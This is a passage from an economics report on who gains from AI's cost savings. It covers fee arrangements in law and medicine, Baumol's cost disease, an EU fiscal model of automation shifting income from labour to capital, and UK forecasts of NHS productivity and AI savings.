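Companies with their own lawyers are in much the same position as KPMG. They know how long a contract should take, and they can ask several firms for a fixed price or rent the program and draft the contract themselves. Because they can do without a law firm, there is a limit to what a firm can charge them for routine work, whatever it says about its costs. They are the clients most likely to ask for a discount when a firm discloses that it uses AI, a reaction that firms reportedly feared, according to the Bloomberg Law article.

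People who need a lawyer once in their lives have none of these advantages. Many injured people in the United States hire a lawyer who works for a share of the compensation, often a third. At that share, a $90,000 settlement gives the lawyer $30,000 and the client $60,000. If AI cuts the work from 100 hours to 70, the lawyer's earnings rise from $300 an hour to about $429, and the client still receives $60,000. Clients benefit from the saving if lawyers compete by advertising a smaller share, or if they accept small claims that used to cost too much to pursue. The second seems likelier, because clients rarely compare percentages, and it would help people who now go without a lawyer.

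### Who pays, who can leave and how they set the price

| Case | Who pays | Can the payer leave? | How the parties set the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit to a doctor with an AI scribe | Insurer at first, then employers and patients | Hardly, if the doctor belongs to a large hospital group | A fixed rate per code, and the doctor's note determines the code |
| KPMG's audit | The client | Yes | Negotiation |
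| A company's contracts | The client | Yes, or it can do the work itself | Hours times rates, or a fixed price |
| An injury claim | The client, out of the compensation | Hardly, once the case has begun | A share that both agree at the start |

In medicine, the patient chooses the doctor, but the insurer pays most of the bill. A patient who likes having the doctor look at them during the visit has no reason to ask which billing code it produced. The insurer does care about the code, but it cannot easily drop a provider the way KPMG threatened to drop its auditor, because few employers would buy a plan that excludes the main hospital in town. KPMG would only have had to explain its books to a new auditor.

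How the parties set the price matters at least as much. If Grant Thornton's contract had paid it for each risk it recorded in KPMG's accounts, a program that reads every document would have found more risks and raised the fee, and KPMG would have used its own program to dispute them. American doctors and insurers have roughly this arrangement.

A clinic paid a fixed yearly sum for each patient, regardless of diagnoses, would keep the time its AI scribe saved and have no reason to record more diagnoses. Payments to private Medicare plans do depend on diagnoses, so fuller notes bring the insurer more money, and the doctor gains only if the insurer shares it.

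Participants in the Peterson workshop generally favoured a smaller change, lowering the price of the codes. In the short run, insurers could pay less for level 4 and 5 visits at practices whose coding levels have suddenly jumped. In the longer run, they could revalue the codes to reflect how AI has changed the time and effort visits take. If an AI scribe removes the typing from a level 4 visit, the visit should be worth fewer points. Buyers would at last receive part of the saving, but doctors who still type their own notes would take the same cut.

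## Tax-funded services and the public budget

State schools don't charge parents, so changes in their costs show up in the public budget. The later part of Baumol's 1967 paper discusses this problem in American cities. Cities spent most of their money on schools, and much of the rest on police, hospitals, social services and inspections, where Baumol saw little room for productivity to rise. Reforming mayors took office expecting to find the money they needed by ending waste and corruption, and were puzzled when they could not. Baumol argued that city budgets would keep rising however well people ran them, a trend "for which no man and no group should be blamed".

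Public services can become more expensive without requiring higher tax rates. Suppose a town has 100 equally paid workers, and a 10 per cent income tax pays for ten of them to teach. If everyone's pay doubles, the teachers cost twice as much, but the tax also brings in twice as much. The rate has to rise only if the town wants more teachers as it gets richer, or if its taxable income grows more slowly than teachers' pay.

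Baumol saw cities losing their tax base as better-off families left for the suburbs. A city that raised its tax rates to make up the loss risked driving out more of them. Other costs, such as traffic delays, were growing faster than the population. If each driver delays every other driver a little, doubling the number of drivers roughly quadruples the total delay. Baumol concluded that cities could not solve these problems on their own and supported a proposal for federal funding.

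### The budget in symbols

AI poses both of the town's problems for national governments too. Bastani and colleagues built their model to measure these problems in the European Union. The model has a market sector and a public-service sector, which covers public administration, defence, education, health and social work. In both sectors, AI moves tasks from labour to capital, as described earlier. The government provides public services free and taxes labour more heavily than capital.

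Leaving out interest on debt, the deficit as a share of value added (roughly, the economy's total income) is

d = g − tL·l − tK·(1 − l) − tC·(1 − g) − z

Here g is the share of value added spent on public services and l is labour's share. The rates tL, tK and tC are the taxes on labour income, capital income and private consumption, and z is all other taxes minus pensions and other spending.

In the 27 EU countries in 2023, public services accounted for 18.3 per cent of value added and labour received 51.9 per cent. Tax rates were 37.0 per cent on labour, 19.6 per cent on capital and 19.6 per cent on consumption. Out of every €100 of value added, governments therefore raised about €45 from the three taxes and spent about €18 on public services, leaving about €26 for pensions and everything else.

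If z stays the same share of value added, the deficit changes by

Δd = (1 + tC)·Δg − (tL − tK)·Δl

A one-percentage-point rise in the share going to public services costs the budget about 1.2 points, because governments also lose the tax on the private consumption that public services replace, while a one-point shift of income from labour to capital costs the budget 0.17 points.

### Why equal automation still makes public services dearer

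In the EU calibration, capital performs 54 per cent of tasks in the market sector but 22 per cent in public services. If it took over another five in every hundred tasks in each sector, the cost of a unit of output would fall by about 1.25 per cent in both, according to the model's equations.

Competition in the market sector then pushes wages up until unit cost is back where it started. Labour makes up 46 per cent of that cost, so wages rise by about 2.8 per cent. Schools and hospitals must pay the same wages, and labour makes up 78 per cent of their cost, so the pay rise adds about 2.1 per cent. Automation saved 1.25 per cent, which leaves public services costing 0.9 per cent more relative to market goods. Public services would have to automate faster than the market sector to avoid this increase.

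The 54 and 22 per cent figures are rough estimates. Bastani and colleagues infer the share of tasks that capital performs from the share of income it receives. In the market sector, that income includes the earnings of the self-employed and the value of living in one's own home. The official value of public output leaves out any return on the buildings and equipment that governments own, which lowers the figure for public services. Governments are the main employers of teachers and nurses, so they may also be able to hold pay in these jobs below what the market sector offers, at least for a time.

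### Twelve per cent growth and a larger deficit

The main scenario moves 5 per cent of market tasks and 2.5 per cent of public-service tasks from labour to capital. This is a large change, since labour's share of corporate income worldwide fell by about five points between 1975 and 2012. With an assumed saving of 20 per cent per task, output grows by 12 per cent.

The effect on the deficit depends on how many services the government provides. If it supplies what households would choose if they paid the full cost, public services grow by 11.3 per cent and the deficit rises by 0.87 points of value added. That rise in the deficit is about two thirds of the increase in age-related spending that the European Commission projects from 2022 to 2070. If the government instead keeps the quantity of services unchanged, the deficit falls by 1.54 points, even though output then grows by 14 per cent.

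The Baumol effect explains little of the increase. Public services become 1.5 per cent more expensive relative to market goods, which adds less than 0.1 points. The other 0.79 points come from the tax base, because labour's share of value added falls by about 4.5 points and governments tax capital income 17 points less heavily than labour income. Wages grow by 2.8 per cent and capital income by 23 per cent. Tax revenue therefore grows more slowly than the economy, while spending on services grows as fast as the economy.

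The second scenario improves the budget because schools and hospitals provide nothing extra while private consumption grows by 17 per cent. Voters may not accept that for long. Between the two scenarios, governments in the model could let public services grow by 7.3 per cent without a larger deficit, though people would want more than that.

Automating public services faster can increase the deficit. If the quantity of services follows demand, the deficit rises by 0.83 points when the public sector automates nothing and by 0.92 points when it automates as fast as the market sector. Automation makes each lesson or operation cheaper, but it also enlarges the economy and so raises demand for services, while all the additional income goes to lightly taxed capital. If the quantity of services is fixed, faster public automation improves the budget, because the government keeps the saving instead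 of spending it on more services.

AI that helps teachers and doctors work faster, without taking over their tasks, makes services cheaper and leaves labour's share within each sector unchanged, so the deficit falls under both rules. If only market workers become more productive, as in Baumol's original argument, the deficit grows when services follow demand.

The gap between labour and capital taxes also explains most of the variation between countries. Slovakia taxes labour 29 points more heavily than capital, and its deficit rises by 1.43 points in the scenario where services follow demand. Luxembourg's gap is 7 points, and its deficit rises by 0.41 points.

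### Who owns the new machines

These results assume that firms can rent as much capital as they want at an unchanged price, and that EU residents own all that capital. The table shows how the deficit changes, in points of value added, under other assumptions.

| Assumption about capital | Services follow demand | Services stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited supply, EU owners | +0.87 | −1.54 |
| No additional capital available | +0.47 | −0.34 |
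| Foreign owners of the added capital, who pay tax where it operates | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| Foreign owners of the added capital, who pay tax at home | +2.9 | +2.9 |

If firms cannot get more capital, its price rises as they compete for it, and the saving on each automated task shrinks from 20 per cent to 3 or 4. Displaced workers compete for the remaining tasks, so wages fall by 9 to 10 per cent and public services become cheaper, reversing the cost disease as in the earlier example of teachers in a town whose offices laid off staff. Output grows by only 0.6 per cent. Bastani and colleagues suggest treating this case as the short run, before investors have built new data centres, and the main scenario as the long run.

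Foreign ownership changes the answer more. If investors abroad finance all the added capital and pay tax in their own countries, Europe collects no capital or consumption tax on the income it earns. Residents gain only their 2.8 per cent pay rise, so they want hardly any more public services, and the two rules give nearly the same result. The deficit then rises even if services don't grow. Taxing the income where the machines operate recovers most of the loss. Europe buys much of its AI from American companies, so foreign ownership is probably the most relevant of the four cases for AI software, though less so for machines that European firms buy and own.

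### Pensions, jobs and the size of the saving

Whether the deficit rises also depends on pensions and other cash benefits, which equal 17.6 per cent of value added in the EU. The main scenario assumes that they grow as fast as the economy. If governments raise them only in line with prices, their share of value added falls by 2.0 percentage points, and if they follow wages, it falls by 1.5. Either fall exceeds the 0.87-point rise in the deficit when services follow demand, so the budget as a whole would improve. The improvement would come at the expense of pensioners, whose benefits would grow by at most 2.8 per cent while value added, measured in market goods, grew by 12.6 per cent.

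The model also leaves out unemployment, because every displaced worker finds another job at the going wage. If one worker in fifty instead lost their job and received half their old pay in benefits, governments would lose about 0.4% of value added in labour tax and spend another 0.5% on benefits, using the EU's figures. That would roughly double the increase in the deficit, before counting the lost output.

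Bastani and colleagues also assume a pace of automation instead of letting firms choose it. In their model, taxes fall on households and don't affect a firm's choice between a worker and a machine. In practice, employers' social contributions add to the cost of a worker, and other economists have argued that the American tax system leads firms to automate too much for this reason. If so, the gap between the tax rates on labour and capital would speed up the shift of income towards capital as well as make that shift costly for governments. Narrowing the gap might then do more for the budget than it does in the model.

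Changing the assumed saving of 20 per cent per task has little effect on the deficit. The figure comes from experiments in which AI assisted workers, and applying it to automation assumes that replacing workers would save a similar amount. With a saving of 30 per cent, the deficit rises by 0.92 points instead of 0.87 when services follow demand, and falls by 1.69 instead of 1.54 when they stay fixed. The differences are small because the loss of tax revenue depends on how many tasks move to capital, not on how much each one saves.

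The model may overstate growth in demand for public services because it assumes that demand rises in proportion to income. *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), a report by Britain's official fiscal forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, assumes that a 1 per cent rise in income raises demand for health care by 0.8 per cent. Applying that figure to all public services would cut their growth from 11.3 to roughly 9 per cent, still more than the 7.3 per cent that governments could afford without a larger deficit.

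### Health spending over fifty years

The British forecaster also examined how tax revenue would change if AI shifted income away from labour. In its illustration, wages and salaries fall from 40 to 20 per cent of national income by 2075–76, while total national income stays the same. Tax revenue falls by nearly 4 points of national income, because the effective tax rate is 46 per cent on wages and 27 per cent on profits. This 19-point gap is close to the EU's 17, so the two estimates differ mainly in how much income moves. Halving the wage share is at the extreme end of published scenarios, and labour's share in Britain has hardly changed since the mid-1980s.

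The two sources seem to disagree about Baumol's mechanism. The Office for Budget Responsibility projects that public health spending will rise from 8 per cent of national income in 2030–31 to 13 per cent in 2075–76. Real health spending grows by 2.5 per cent a year, of which rising incomes account for 1.2 points, ageing for 0.4 and other cost pressures for about 1. In 2024 the OBR attributed roughly three quarters of these other pressures to the Baumol effect. Without them, health spending would reach only 9 per cent of national income.

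The figures are compatible because they measure different things. An increase of three quarters of a point a year compounds to about 40 per cent over 45 years, while a single burst of automation in the European model raises the relative cost of services by 1.5 per cent. Bastani and colleagues show only that AI adds little to the cost disease, which could still be large.

Whether the British projection comes true depends largely on productivity in the National Health Service (NHS). NHS England's *Productivity plan* puts its historical growth at about 0.6 per cent a year, while the Office for Budget Responsibility expects 1.4 per cent a year in the whole economy. The plan requires 2 per cent a year from 2025–26 to 2028–29, which it estimates would save £17 billion. If the NHS sustained that rate for decades, health care would stop being a stagnant service. But productivity fell by about 25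 per cent in 2020–21 and has not fully recovered, so four years of growth at 2 per cent would mostly be recovery from that fall.

### Two days a month

Ministers expect AI to provide part of the improvement. In July 2026 the NHS announced £10 billion of spending on technology over three years, including AI tools that take notes and direct patients to the right service. Global Government Forum's *UK National Health Service to use AI for faster care delivery* (2026) reports that officials expect £41 billion of benefits over a decade, an average of about £4 billion a year. The UK government's *Departmental Efficiency Plans* put the planned day-to-day budget for health and social care in 2025–26 at £202 billion, so the yearly benefits would equal about 2 per cent of it. These benefits may not all be savings, since official appraisals often put a value on things such as patients' time.

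One part of the programme gives Microsoft's Copilot assistant to about 505,000 staff. Officials expect it to save each of them two days of administration a month. This matches the result of a trial with 30,000 people, which reported savings of 43 minutes a day (Constantin, 2026, *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*). Over 20 working days, that adds up to a little over 14 hours. Forty-three minutes is nearly a tenth of the working day, about three times the average saving that Danish chatbot users reported in the survey described earlier.

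If the forecast is right, staff will save about 12 million days a year, the work of some 55,000 full-time employees. This reduces the budget only if the NHS then employs fewer people than it otherwise would. If nurses and doctors spend the time with patients instead, the patients gain and taxpayers pay the same as before.

Ministers have promised both more care and lower spending. *Budget 2026* (Pye, 2026) reports that the chancellor, John Healey, announced a review of NHS productivity and AI "so staff can spend time with patients, not admin", as part of an overhaul intended to reduce spending. The hospital evidence for AI note-taking tools concerns more care, not lower cost. A study by Great Ormond Street Hospital estimated that giving the tools to 11,000 emergency clinicians could make room for 9,000 more consultations a day. That is nearly one a day for each clinician, whereas American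 doctors with AI scribes fitted in half a visit more a week. Emergency departments have queues of patients to fill any spare time, which may explain some of the difference, but hardly all of it.

Britain's National Audit Office, which audits public spending, has told public bodies not to assume that productivity gains from AI will become savings for the whole organisation, according to Digital Watch's *UK NAO guide sets AI oversight questions for public bodies*. The government expects digital technology and AI to save £45 billion a year. Dunton (2026), in *Cabinet Office and HM Treasury urged to ‘up their game’*, reports that the auditors think departments need better workforce planning to achieve this. The National Audit Office's *Effective government workforce planning is key* puts the pay bill for Britain's 6.2 million public employees at £260 billion, so the expected saving is about 17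 per cent of it. Some of the money could come from cheaper buildings, contracts or paperwork, but a saving that large would be hard to reach without employing fewer people.

Markson (2026) reports in *Government efficiency plans could be more ambitious, says NAO boss* that Gareth Davies, head of the National Audit Office, called the government's 2025 efficiency plans "more soundly based" than earlier ones but thought some departments could aim higher. The plans include £9.1 billion of gains in health and social care by 2028–29, from all sources, not only AI.

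Such gains are difficult to check afterwards. *NHS data counters claims* (Koopman, 2026) describes a dispute over a £330 million contract with the American software company Palantir. According to NHS data, the company's hospital tool cut delays by as much as 28 per cent, but earlier findings had shown "no improvement". Even if the NHS figure is right, hospitals may use the shorter delays to treat more patients with the same budget rather than spend less. To find a cash saving, a department has to know what its services cost and why. The National Audit Office found in 2025 that departments know their total costs but often don't know what drives them (*Government urged to improve cost data to help boost public service productivity*).
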